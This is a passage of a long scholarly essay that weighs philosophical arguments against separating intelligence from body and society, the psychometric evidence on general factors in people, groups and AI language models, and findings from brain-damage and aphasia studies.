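In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argue that a creature and its world take shape together through what the creature does. They call this view enactive, and they reject the idea that a mind builds an internal picture of a world that is already there. One premise is that bodies determine what there is to perceive. Pigeons, for example, have more kinds of colour receptor than people do, and probably see colours that people can't. Another is that action shapes perception. Richard Held and Alan Hein kept kittens in the dark and brought them into the light only in pairs, with one kitten walking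 about and pulling a carriage in which the other rode. The riders saw much the same things as the walkers, but afterwards they couldn't guide their movements by sight. Varela, Thompson and Rosch conclude that cognition consists in a history of bodily activity, which is a claim of constitutive dependence.

The kittens show that movement helps cause normal vision, and the pigeons show that what a creature perceives varies with its body, but neither shows that something without a body would perceive or think nothing. To support that stronger claim, enactivists appeal to a theory that Varela developed earlier with the biologist Humberto Maturana, which identifies cognition with living, the process by which an organism continually produces and maintains itself. On this theory, a bacterium has cognition and a chess program has none, however well it plays. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is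 just a long and difficult goal in a complicated environment, and that an equally difficult goal in a digital environment could demand as much intelligence.

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, also think that living things have something machines lack, but they deny that it comes from merely having a body. They argue that a robot and a language model both turn a preset kind of input into a preset kind of output, and that choosing a movement is in principle no more special than choosing a word. The robot can choose where to look, which may help it learn causes faster, but a program with a large enough record of the right observations could learn the same causes.

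Beaulieu and Kriegman think organisms are special because they maintain their own bodies and can change what those bodies respond to. A phone can display warnings as its battery runs down, but running out does it no harm, because it works just as well once someone charges it. A light sensor can't turn itself into a smoke detector. Their best counterexample is a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s, in which metal threads grew in a chemical solution. Pask supplied current only to threads whose output showed some sensitivity to sound, and the device grew a crude ear that nobody had designed. Beaulieu and Kriegman reserve the word "embodied" for systems that take part in their own design and upkeep. By that standard, a program that can't move might be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

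They make a reasonable case that such machines would adapt better to problems where nobody knows the important variables in advance, but it doesn't follow that intelligence requires this. A scientist who needs to detect X-rays builds an instrument instead of growing a new organ, and they don't show that a machine couldn't design one too.

### New uses for things

The psychologist James Gibson coined the term "affordance" for something that an object lets a creature do, as a chair affords sitting. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman use affordances to argue that no algorithm can have general intelligence:

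1. Organisms have goals of their own, because they must keep themselves alive, and they find new uses for things in pursuing those goals.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only work with possibilities that its program already defines.
4. So no algorithm can find new uses as organisms do, and general intelligence requires this.

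The second premise is plausible. A screwdriver can open a paint tin, wedge a door or serve as the tip of a fishing spear, and none of these follows from its use on screws. The third is doubtful, because a program can define possibilities without listing them. Twenty-six letters and a space are enough to write down uses of a screwdriver that no programmer thought of. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman can answer that a program wouldn't recognise a new use as useful, since it has no needs. The argument then depends mainly on the first premise, and on whether a goal supplied by someone else could serve a program as well as a goal of its own.

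The argument applies to algorithms whether or not they control a body. A robot that runs a program would fail for the same reason as a chatbot, so giving the chatbot arms and cameras would not help.

### Thinking with a notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some thinking takes place outside the head. In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. They argue that something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job that would count as thinking inside the head. They also argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and conclude that his belief about the address is partly in the notebook.

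Adams and Aizawa reply that such arguments confuse coupling with constitution. Otto's constant use of the notebook doesn't make it part of his mind. They add that thoughts have meaning in themselves, whereas ink marks mean something only because people have agreed how to read them. Harnad draws the same distinction between meaning for the system and meaning for its readers.

Clark answered the thinking pencil objection by asking whether a single neuron in a monkey's brain thinks because it is coupled to the monkey. A neuron doesn't think on its own, but it is part of something that does. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that notebooks are also parts of a thinking system. For that, Clark and Chalmers rely on their first premise, that only what a process does matters, not where it happens or in what material. The premise is functionalist, so it also supports the idea that a computer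 could think.

Even if Otto's notebook is part of his thinking, Inga manages without one, so the example shows that thinking can include the surroundings, not that it must. Barack and Jaegle hold the stronger view that intelligence always belongs to an agent together with its context, because an agent's performance generally changes when the context does. They infer that the intelligence of different agents can't be compared on a common scale, which would mean that intelligence can't be measured separately from context. But one agent may perform well in many more contexts than another, and that is a difference between the agents.

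### Reasoning in company

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. They note that people who reason alone mostly look for support for what they already believe and accept weak arguments for it, but judge other people's arguments more strictly. This makes sense if reasoning evolved to persuade others and to avoid being fooled by them, but would be a strange defect if it evolved to help individuals find the truth by themselves.

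One of the tasks they discuss uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which ones they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E alone or E and 4. About one person in ten solves the task alone, but in one experiment three-quarters of the groups that discussed it solved it.

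This is good evidence that people reason better with others. But some people solve the task alone, and an ability can do things it didn't evolve to do. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before any animal flew with them. A machine also needn't share people's bias towards their own opinions. If it does, a second copy could act as its critic, which would be a kind of company but not a human society.

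Society may matter more as a source of knowledge than as a source of debate. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who found that small, isolated populations can lose their ancestors' technologies when the networks that passed on the skills break down. Oudeyer adds that culture keeps changing the problems people face, so children have to keep learning new rules. Oudeyer also says that infants can guess what others want and offer help before they have mastered language. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* traces symphonies and scientific theories to a combination of language, invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. These arguments all concern human achievement, however. A language model inherits much of what culture has produced without having helped to produce it, and nobody has shown that an intelligent system must both inherit culture and contribute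 to it.

### A list of requirements

Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, combines many of these arguments into a list of twenty-three requirements for general intelligence and examines six in depth: symbol grounding, causal reasoning, embodiment, cultural transmission, participation in institutions, and the ability to deal with other agents' incentives. Bakshi calls these six non-reducible, meaning that none is a form of another and that progress on one doesn't automatically bring progress on the rest. For example, a system could connect every symbol to the right thing and still know only what tends to occur together, not what would happen if it intervened. Bakshi concludes that neither a single advance in design nor any amount of scaling can produce general intelligence by itself.

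Bakshi's twenty-three properties could all be distinct without all being necessary for intelligence. Bakshi requires each to be necessary for any general intelligence, not only the human kind, but admits that human intelligence is the only example available. Some of the support concerns legal status, but a system that can't be a witness or sign a contract may lack standing in court without lacking intelligence. Bakshi is cautious about embodiment, and says that the strong claim, that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence".

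Non-reducibility also supports the view that intelligence can be separated. Bakshi writes that a system could reason flawlessly about causes and still lack the bodily history that shapes human concepts. If that is possible, at least causal reasoning can be separated from the body.

### What each argument would rule out

The arguments differ in how much they would exclude if they were sound.

| Argument | If sound, its effect on separability |
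| --- | --- |
| Varela, Thompson and Rosch | Bars it in principle: only living bodies have cognition |
| Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman | Bars it in principle for anything that runs an algorithm, including a robot |
| Barack and Jaegle | Bars separability in measurement in principle |
| Harnad | Bars understanding from ungrounded symbols, but allows grounding without a full human-like body |
| Bakshi | Bars any route that meets only some of the requirements, if all are necessary |
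| Dreyfus | Bars intelligence built only from stored descriptions; makes other routes harder |
| Brooks | Makes it hard: skipping perception and movement is a poor research strategy |
| Beaulieu and Kriegman | Makes it hard: without self-maintenance, machines depend on designers for new kinds of input |
| Clark and Chalmers | Concerns humans: some human thinking extends into the surroundings |
| Mercier and Sperber | Concerns humans: their reasoning evolved for argument and works best there |

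The first two arguments are the most ambitious. The enactive view makes self-maintenance part of what cognition is, so no performance by a machine could count against it. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, however, predict a failure that can be tested for, and they would have to give up a premise if a program kept finding useful new uses for things in situations unlike any in its training.

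## What correlations among test scores show, in people and in AI models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists have concluded that a single capacity lies behind all the scores. If they are right, intelligence can be measured on its own and perhaps also has a mechanism of its own. But the same pattern of scores could come from several quite different mechanisms, some of which involve no single capacity.

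### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman calculated the correlations among schoolchildren's marks in classics, French, English and mathematics and their ability to tell musical notes apart. All the correlations were positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. (A correlation of 0 means that one score is no help in predicting the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other exactly.) Spearman supposed that each score depends on a general factor, g, shared by all the tests, and on something specific to the test. He thought of g as a kind of mental energy.

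Researchers have found the pattern almost everywhere they have looked. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) summarises earlier research in which people's scores on a wide range of tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores. It also cites studies that found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer.

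To see where these percentages come from, suppose several hundred people take four tests (vocabulary, arithmetic, mental rotation and memory for digits) and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5.

1. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. Variance measures how much people differ, so the four tests have a total variance of 4.
2. Combine each person's four scores into one, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Choose the weights that make the combined score vary as much as possible. This combined score is the first principal component. Here the tests all correlate equally, so the best weights are equal, at ½ each.
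3. Calculate the variance of the combined score, which statisticians call the component's eigenvalue. The four tests contribute 1 each, the 12 ordered pairs of tests contribute 0.5 each, and the squared weights multiply the total by ¼:

$$\lambda_1 = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(4 \times 1 + 12 \times 0.5) = 2.5$$

4. Divide by the total variance. The first component takes 2.5/4, or 62.5%, and each of the three others takes 12.5%.

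For k tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

The share of variance that the first component explains mostly reflects the average correlation among the tests, but it also depends on the number of tests. With four uncorrelated tests, the first component still explains 25%. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, it explains 62.5% with four tests and 55% with ten.

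Factor analysis is a related method that first sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test, including measurement error. In the example it finds one factor, which accounts for half the variance. A test's correlation with a factor is called its loading, and here each test has a loading of about 0.71. If two tests have only this factor in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings, 0.71 × 0.71, which is about 0.5.

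A single capacity would therefore explain these scores perfectly. But the calculation uses only the correlations, so its result would be the same whatever had produced them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute (2026) distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes it. Nobody seriously disputes psychometric g, but psychological g is a hypothesis that needs evidence other than the size of the first component.

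Even if g is psychologically real, much of the interdependence critique is unaffected. A general factor describes how people differ from one another, and something everyone has can't explain those differences. Everyone who took these tests had a body and had grown up among other people, so a strong general factor is no evidence that anyone could be intelligent without either.

Most psychologists now put other abilities between g and the individual tests. *More than just 1 g* contrasts Spearman's two levels with hierarchical models in which the middle level includes fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised ability (knowledge and verbal skill), speed and short-term memory. The standard view is that fluid reasoning is the closest of these to g, and some psychologists think the two are the same. Another line of research suggests that crystallised ability is closest, which would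 mean that g depends a good deal on what people have learned from their culture.

### Thomson's sampling model

The British educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear in test scores even when there is no general capacity. Suppose a mind has 1,000 independent elements, which could be nerve connections, facts or habits of thought. Each person is strong in some and weak in others by chance. Each test draws on a random 500 of them, and the score is the sum of their strengths. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 elements, so their scores have a correlation of about 250/500, or 0.5.

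Four such tests give the same eigenvalue of 2.5 and the same 62.5%. The correlations don't depend on elements common to all the tests, which could be mistaken for g under another name. About 62 of the 1,000 elements fall into all four tests, but with ten tests only about one falls into all of them, and every pair still correlates at 0.5.

In 2009 David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn revived Thomson's model and concluded that test scores alone can't distinguish it from Spearman's. Critics usually object that the model predicts the strongest correlations between similar tests, which should share the most elements, but the results don't always fit. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, argued this forcefully. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem very similar, but scores on the two tests correlate only modestly, while some tests with nothing obvious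 in common correlate strongly. Thomson's supporters can correctly answer that nobody knows which elements a test uses, but this also makes the model hard to refute.

### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed that the positive manifold develops during childhood. They called their model mutualism and borrowed its mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

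$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here x_i is the level of one ability and a_i is its rate of growth. K_i is the level at which the ability would stop growing if it had no help, and it depends on a person's genes and surroundings. M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i. The first term on the right makes an ability grow and then level off at K_i. The second term adds growth from every other ability, as when a child who reads well learns more from the wording of arithmetic problems. Growth stops when

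$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

If reading and reasoning help each other with M = 0.5, a child whose limit is 10 for each ends up with 20 in both. A second child has the same limit for reading but a limit of 16 for reasoning. She ends up with 28 in reasoning and, because her stronger reasoning helps her reading, 24 in reading.

Across many children, the abilities correlate even if their limits are unrelated. If there are four abilities, M is about 0.16 between every pair, and the limits are independent and equally variable, the correlations are 0.5, as in the example of the four tests. So Spearman's single factor, Thomson's thousand elements and four abilities that strengthen one another can all produce the same table of correlations.

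Mutualism predicts that being better at one ability speeds the growth of others, which researchers can check by testing the same people more than once. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart, and reported in 2017 that those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and that those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. This fits the prediction, but the study was observational, and something else, such as a better school, could have sped up both. Mutualism also seems to predict that the general factor grows stronger through childhood, as the abilities have more time to affect one another. Gilles Gignac, Ilić's co-author, compared test results from age two and a half to ninety in 2014 and found the factor about equally strong throughout, which counts against at least the simplest version of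 mutualism.

### Shared processes that act as bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, resembles Thomson's but is more specific about what tests share. Every test uses some processes specific to its subject, such as knowing words or picturing shapes. Most tests also use executive processes, which hold information in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. Someone who loses track halfway through will probably do badly on both a word problem and a mental rotation task, even though the two seem to have little in common.

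Executive processes work as a bottleneck. People who are weak in them do badly on many different tests, because a large vocabulary can't compensate for losing track of the problem. This explains why fluid reasoning tests, which demand a lot of attention and memory, correlate so well with other tests. It also fits a common (though disputed) finding that tests correlate more strongly among people with lower scores, since executive processes limit their performance more often.

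A defender of g could reply that Kovacs and Conway have found g and renamed it. Kovacs and Conway would answer that there are several executive processes, that different tests use different ones, and that no single process is used in all of them. Both sides accept that something fairly general limits performance, but they disagree about whether it is one thing.

### The case for a causal g

Krakauer is sceptical about g, the general factor, but fairly summarises the evidence its defenders rely on. General factors from independently assembled sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95. The general factor also predicts success at work, level of education and health.

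The first point shows that g isn't just a product of the particular tests chosen, but Thomson's model also predicts this. Two long series of tests would each use nearly all of the mind's elements, so their totals would agree. As for prediction, an index can predict things without causing them, and Krakauer cites a description of psychometric g as an index that only summarises a system.

Defenders can also cite twin studies, which find that the genes that affect one ability largely affect the others too. This suggests a common cause. But in the mutualism model, a gene that raised only the limit for reasoning would also end up raising reading, as it did for the second child, so shared genetic influence would appear there too.

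The correlations therefore moderately support the view that intelligence can be measured separately, since one number summarises people's scores reasonably well, though it leaves out half or more of the variation. They are much weaker evidence that intelligence has a separate mechanism. Evidence about brain networks that some researchers identify with g, or about whether training can raise g, could better distinguish between the accounts.

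### Do groups have a general factor?

Anita Woolley and colleagues applied Spearman's method to groups in 2010. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgements and bargaining over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first of their two studies, the first factor accounted for 43% of the variance, about as much as g does in individuals.

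Woolley and colleagues used the term collective intelligence for a group's general ability to do well across different tasks. It correlated only weakly, at about 0.15, with the average intelligence of the group's members. It correlated more strongly with how well they read emotions from photographs of eyes, and it was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. These results appeal to critics of the idea that intelligence can be separated from society, because they suggest that how people interact matters more than how clever each of them is.

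Later researchers have disputed most of this. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the published data in 2017 and found that the tasks correlated too weakly to support a general factor. They also noted that a few groups making little effort on any task could produce some of the correlation. In new experiments the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. But in 2021 a team that included Woolley pooled data from 1,356 groups, found the factor again and reported that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skills.

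Whichever side is right, all the rival explanations of g apply to groups too. A talkative and friendly group might do well at everything because its members' separate skills reinforce one another, without any collective capacity. A collective factor also does not show that individuals need company to be intelligent, since the studies compare groups with other groups, not with people working alone.

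### General factors in AI models

To apply the method to AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two simplest hypotheses. The first, which many leaderboards in effect assume, is that every benchmark measures an ability unrelated to the others. The opposite hypothesis is that one factor explains every correlation between benchmarks, and the remaining variation in scores is noise.

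In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many of the models were slight variations on one another, so they removed some with a program that detects clusters of similar scores. They then treated models with similar names and the same number of weights as one, which left 591. They chose twelve tests, including word problems, common-sense questions, reading and academic subjects. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the tests correlated at 0.73 on average and that the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities, as in models of human intelligence, but found only one, a mixture of reading and specialist knowledge.

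They prefer to use "general intelligence" as psychologists do, for the pattern of correlations rather than a level of performance, so a collection of mediocre models could have it. They call their factor "artificial general ability" because it might reflect only achievement, meaning how much a model has learned from its training text, rather than intelligence.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even stronger factor among 156 models. It accounted for 75% of the variance across ten widely used benchmarks, all with loadings above 0.76. They take this to mean that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

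Both percentages are higher than the usual figure for people, but this doesn't mean that models have a more unified intelligence, because the tests and the range of ability are different. If toddlers, teenagers and professors all took the same tests, their scores would correlate very strongly, because the professors would do better at everything. Including both tiny and very large models on a leaderboard raises the correlations in the same way.

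The general factor in models also seems to leave out an ability that is central to it in people. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten recent models on Raven's matrices, which involve finding the missing piece of a pattern. Psychologists regard this as one of the best single tests of g. The models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence. Some models also reported features that weren't in the pictures, so a low score could be due to poor vision rather than poor reasoning.

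The difference between what is hard for people and what is hard for models is clearer. When Haznitrama and colleagues turned the patterns into strings of characters, a small group of people got only about 44% right, compared with 81% for people in an earlier study who saw pictures. Models generally did better with text. In a second test, searching boxes for hidden tokens, people mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened. Several models did badly even when given the full history of their search.

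The choice of benchmarks also matters. Dhar and colleagues found only a limited correlation between models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles designed by Chollet, and their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the reply they prefer. If most of the benchmarks analysed are exams in mathematics, science and programming, a strong general factor shows that models good at one kind of exam tend to be good at the others.

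### Why models are not independent subjects

A psychologist who tests a thousand people can treat them as separate cases. Language models are less independent of one another, for several reasons that Krakauer and Kearns describe:

- They learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they may share strengths and gaps because they have read the same things.
- Developers know the main benchmarks and try to do well on all of them. They may also release only the models that score well.
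- Larger models do better on most tasks, which has no close equivalent in people.
- Later models do better than earlier ones at nearly everything, because their developers designed them to.

The effect of release order is the easiest to calculate. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Release date explained 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, the elementary-school word problems, and 72% on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Because scores on both rise over time, the two benchmarks would correlate at about 0.58 even if they had nothing else in common. Similarly, vocabulary and shoe size correlate in children because both increase with age, which testers of children routinely adjust for.

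Krakauer made a similar adjustment for the 19 models that had scores on five benchmarks, replacing each score with its difference from the score expected for a model of that date. All the correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So release order inflates the general factor in models but doesn't create it. However, the adjustment doesn't remove differences in size and training text, which may be enormous even between models released in the same month.

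### Did the general factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

Krakauer also tracked how the first component changed over time, using four benchmarks: GSM8K, competition mathematics, programming problems, and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
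| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The share peaked when every laboratory was using much the same method, training larger models on more data. Krakauer attributes the later fall to specialisation. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through many steps before answering. A second component in that period seems to separate lengthy reasoning from broad recall. If he is right, earlier models were general partly because laboratories built them in similar ways, and that generality could weaken as methods diverged.

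The last figure, 64%, is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, which Krakauer himself says is too few for a statistical test. He also shuffled the scores to remove any real connection between benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The 64% is therefore compatible with a general factor that had collapsed or one that had hardly changed.

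The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is better supported but still compares eight models with seven. Krakauer's test shows that each period has a general factor, but it does not show that the second one is weaker. When he pools all the models, the first component still explains more than 90% of the variance on the same four benchmarks throughout, though much of that comes from the gap between old and new models. Ceiling effects could also have caused the fall. Once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and more affected by noise, which weakens correlations even if the models are as general as before.

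Krakauer also removes the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks are then negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing the first component would produce negative correlations even if a single capacity produced the scores. In the example of the four tests, everything that remains correlates at −1/3, and for five equally correlated tests the figure is −0.25. The average is therefore no evidence for the trade-off Krakauer infers, in which models gain in one area at the expense of another. However, competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and word problems with programming (0.53), which suggests two narrower abilities below the general factor.

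Another of Krakauer's objections to the whole exercise is that recent models work with search engines and programs that run code. He compares testing them without tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. Like Barack and Jaegle, he concludes that intelligence belongs to the individual and its tools together. A test with tools is certainly more informative about what a model that always has them can do. But the model also has a score without tools, and the difference between the two scores is one way to measure how much the tools contribute.

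### Allowing for the size of a model

Kearns addresses the problem of size in an Oxford master's thesis on construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. If two benchmarks measure mathematical ability, their scores should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with scores on a history quiz. When every benchmark correlates strongly with every other, the second condition fails, and nobody can tell whether a mathematics benchmark measures mathematical ability or just general success at benchmarks.

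He suspects that the general factor in earlier studies mostly reflected model size. To test this, he analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions, which covered subjects such as sarcasm, logical deduction and tracking objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. Model size, measured by the number of weights, explained just under half of the variation in this factor.

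Kearns then proposed the structured capabilities model, in which an AI model's size affects several underlying abilities, and these affect its scores, along with errors specific to each test. Scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing, since a model that knows nothing still gets half the answers right when there are two options. The analysis produced three main factors. The first, mostly related to counting and simple parsing, accounted for 41% of the shared variance. The second, mostly related to sarcasm and common-sense judgement, accounted for 36%, and the third, mostly related to keeping track of many steps, accounted for 14%. He concludes that the single general factor was an illusion caused by size.

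His results only partly support that. He also ran a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size, and it split the general factor in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve probably broke up the general factor, not the allowance for size. The three factors all increase with size, so a general factor could still exist above them, as in hierarchical models of human ability. His model predicted scores on questions he had held back better than an existing method did, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

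In Kearns's thesis, models' scores on the 19 sets of questions correlate at 0.64 on average, and at 0.48 after controlling for the number of weights. Size therefore explains part of the positive correlations among models' scores, but what remains is about as strong as the correlation among human test scores. Some of the remainder may also reflect scale, because two models with the same number of weights can be trained on very different amounts of text. Similarly, expensive cars tend to beat cheap ones on acceleration, braking and quietness, so a factor analysis of cars would find a strong general factor, even though no single part makes a car good at all three.

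## Evidence from brain damage and from missing limbs and senses

Researchers can learn more about whether intelligence has its own machinery from people who have lost part of the brain, or who never had a limb or a sense, than from test correlations, because they can check which abilities are also missing.

In a dissociation, one ability is lost or absent while another is intact. Suppose a stroke leaves a woman able to recognise tools but not faces. Her brain may have separate machinery for faces, or any damage might disrupt face recognition first because faces are harder to tell apart than tools. A patient who recognises faces but not tools rules out the second explanation, because the same task can't be the harder one in both cases. Neurologists call the pair of cases a double dissociation.

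Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two abilities have nothing in common. In a combined printer and scanner, either function can fail while the other works, although both use the same power supply.

### Fluid intelligence after brain damage

Damage to the frontal lobes often leaves a patient's IQ unchanged, even though many neurologists have thought of these lobes as the seat of intelligence. According to *Binet's Error*, the neuroscientist John Duncan explained this by pointing out that IQ tests measure crystallised ability as well as fluid reasoning. He linked fluid reasoning to the multiple-demand network, his name for the frontal and parietal regions that become active during many different difficult tasks.

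Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, tested this idea in 80 patients with injuries to limited areas of the brain. Damage inside the network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, and damage outside it did not. But some language regions lie right beside the network, so the losses could have come from damage to language. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, went back to the same patients to separate the two:

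1. They mapped the multiple-demand network from scans of 63 healthy people who were remembering positions in a grid, and the language network from scans of 220 who were reading sentences or lists of made-up words.
2. They calculated how much of each patient's injury probably fell within each network.
3. They estimated each patient's fluid intelligence before the injury from age and a test of crystallised ability, and compared the estimate with current scores on puzzles made of shapes and letters.

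The more damage patients had in the multiple-demand network, the more fluid intelligence they had lost, with a correlation of about 0.30. For the language network, the correlation was close to zero. Patients also had a minute to list words beginning with a given letter. On this task, after adjustment for fluid intelligence, damage to the language network predicted worse performance (a correlation of about 0.28), but damage to the multiple-demand network did not. The overall size of the injuries can't explain both results.

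This is reasonably good evidence that fluid intelligence depends on some parts of the brain more than others, though a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in loss. It is weaker evidence about the effects of severe language loss, because Woolgar and colleagues excluded patients with obvious aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage.

Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, reached a different conclusion about which regions are important. They gave twelve of Raven's matrices to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and damage on the right had the larger effect. Damage to the multiple-demand network made no difference.

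That last result is weaker than it looks. Of the patients with usable scans, 153 had some damage to the network and only 23 had none. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured damage as the percentage of the injury that lay inside the network, whereas Woolgar's team measured the volume of the network damage. A tiny injury entirely inside the network counts as 100% on the first measure, and a huge one that is half inside counts as 50%, although it destroys far more of the network. The two studies may therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

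Neither study shows that the regions it identified do only one thing. The multiple-demand network also supports attention and short-term memory, much like the executive processes in Kovacs and Conway's theory. Damage to several processes close together in the brain would look the same as damage to a single capacity.

### Does general intelligence belong to the whole brain?

Other researchers have studied g instead of fluid reasoning alone. In *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010) calculated g from a range of tests in 241 patients with brain damage. Lower g was associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal areas and to the fibres connecting distant areas. They suggest that g draws on connections between regions that handle words, space, memory and control.

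*The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) goes further and attributes g to the organisation of the whole connectome, the brain's full set of connections. On this account, g involves many networks and relies on weak, long-range links between them. It also depends on a "small-world" layout, in which most connections are local but a few shortcuts keep any two regions within a few steps of each other.

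If this is right, general intelligence depends on the whole brain, as fuel economy depends on the whole car, and looking for a separate part that produces it is a mistake. But the evidence is mixed. In the same month, *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026) reported on a study in which overall measures of network organisation did not predict intelligence, while the connection patterns of particular regions did. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, which covers nearly 39,000 people, found that people with more fibres between brain regions tended to have higher g. The strongest associations were about 0.3, similar to those for brain size. These associations don't show that the connections cause the differences in g, and they leave most of the variation unexplained.

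A whole-brain account would also only partly support critics of separability. It would count against separability in mechanism, but a brain that uses all its regions to think might still think without help from its body.

### Reasoning with severe language loss

People learn from one another mainly through language, so a mind that could reason without it would depend less on society, at least once it had matured. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. As evidence that it is not necessary, they cite people with severe aphasia who can still do mathematics, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what someone else believes. Brain scans of healthy people also show little activity in language regions during arithmetic or logic. As evidence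 that language is not sufficient, they cite people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, who have varying degrees of intellectual disability but an intact command of word meanings and sentence structure.

Earlier, Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley reviewed the evidence on global aphasia, a near-total loss of language. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* summarises their review as showing that such patients could still do arithmetic, hold information in memory and suppress automatic responses.

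*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R., who had both lost much of the left side of the brain, including most of the language network. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and in writing S.A. named 24 of 60 and P.R. named two. The study concludes that healthy people use the language network when they interpret events without words, but that it isn't required.

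However, both S.A. and P.R. did well at matching words to pictures. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* objects to the whole line of evidence on the grounds that most of the well-known cases had lost grammar but still knew what words meant, and perhaps still had some inner speech. The paper's own patients with the most severe aphasia failed even simple word-picture matching, and they had trouble with reasoning too.

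Fedorenko and colleagues' partial answer is that language regions lie close to other systems, so a large injury often destroys both. One person who reasons well without language is therefore better evidence than many who reason badly. But this argument works only if the person has no language left, and S.A. and P.R. had kept some. Their cases show that people can reason without grammar or fluent speech, but are weaker evidence that people can reason without any words.

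These patients had also grown up with language, so at most they show that reasoning can work without language once it has developed. To address whether it can develop without language, Fedorenko and colleagues turn to deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, and who may spend years with almost no language. These children can still learn mathematics and relational reasoning, though with delays and with harm to other aspects of their thinking.

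### Children who can barely move

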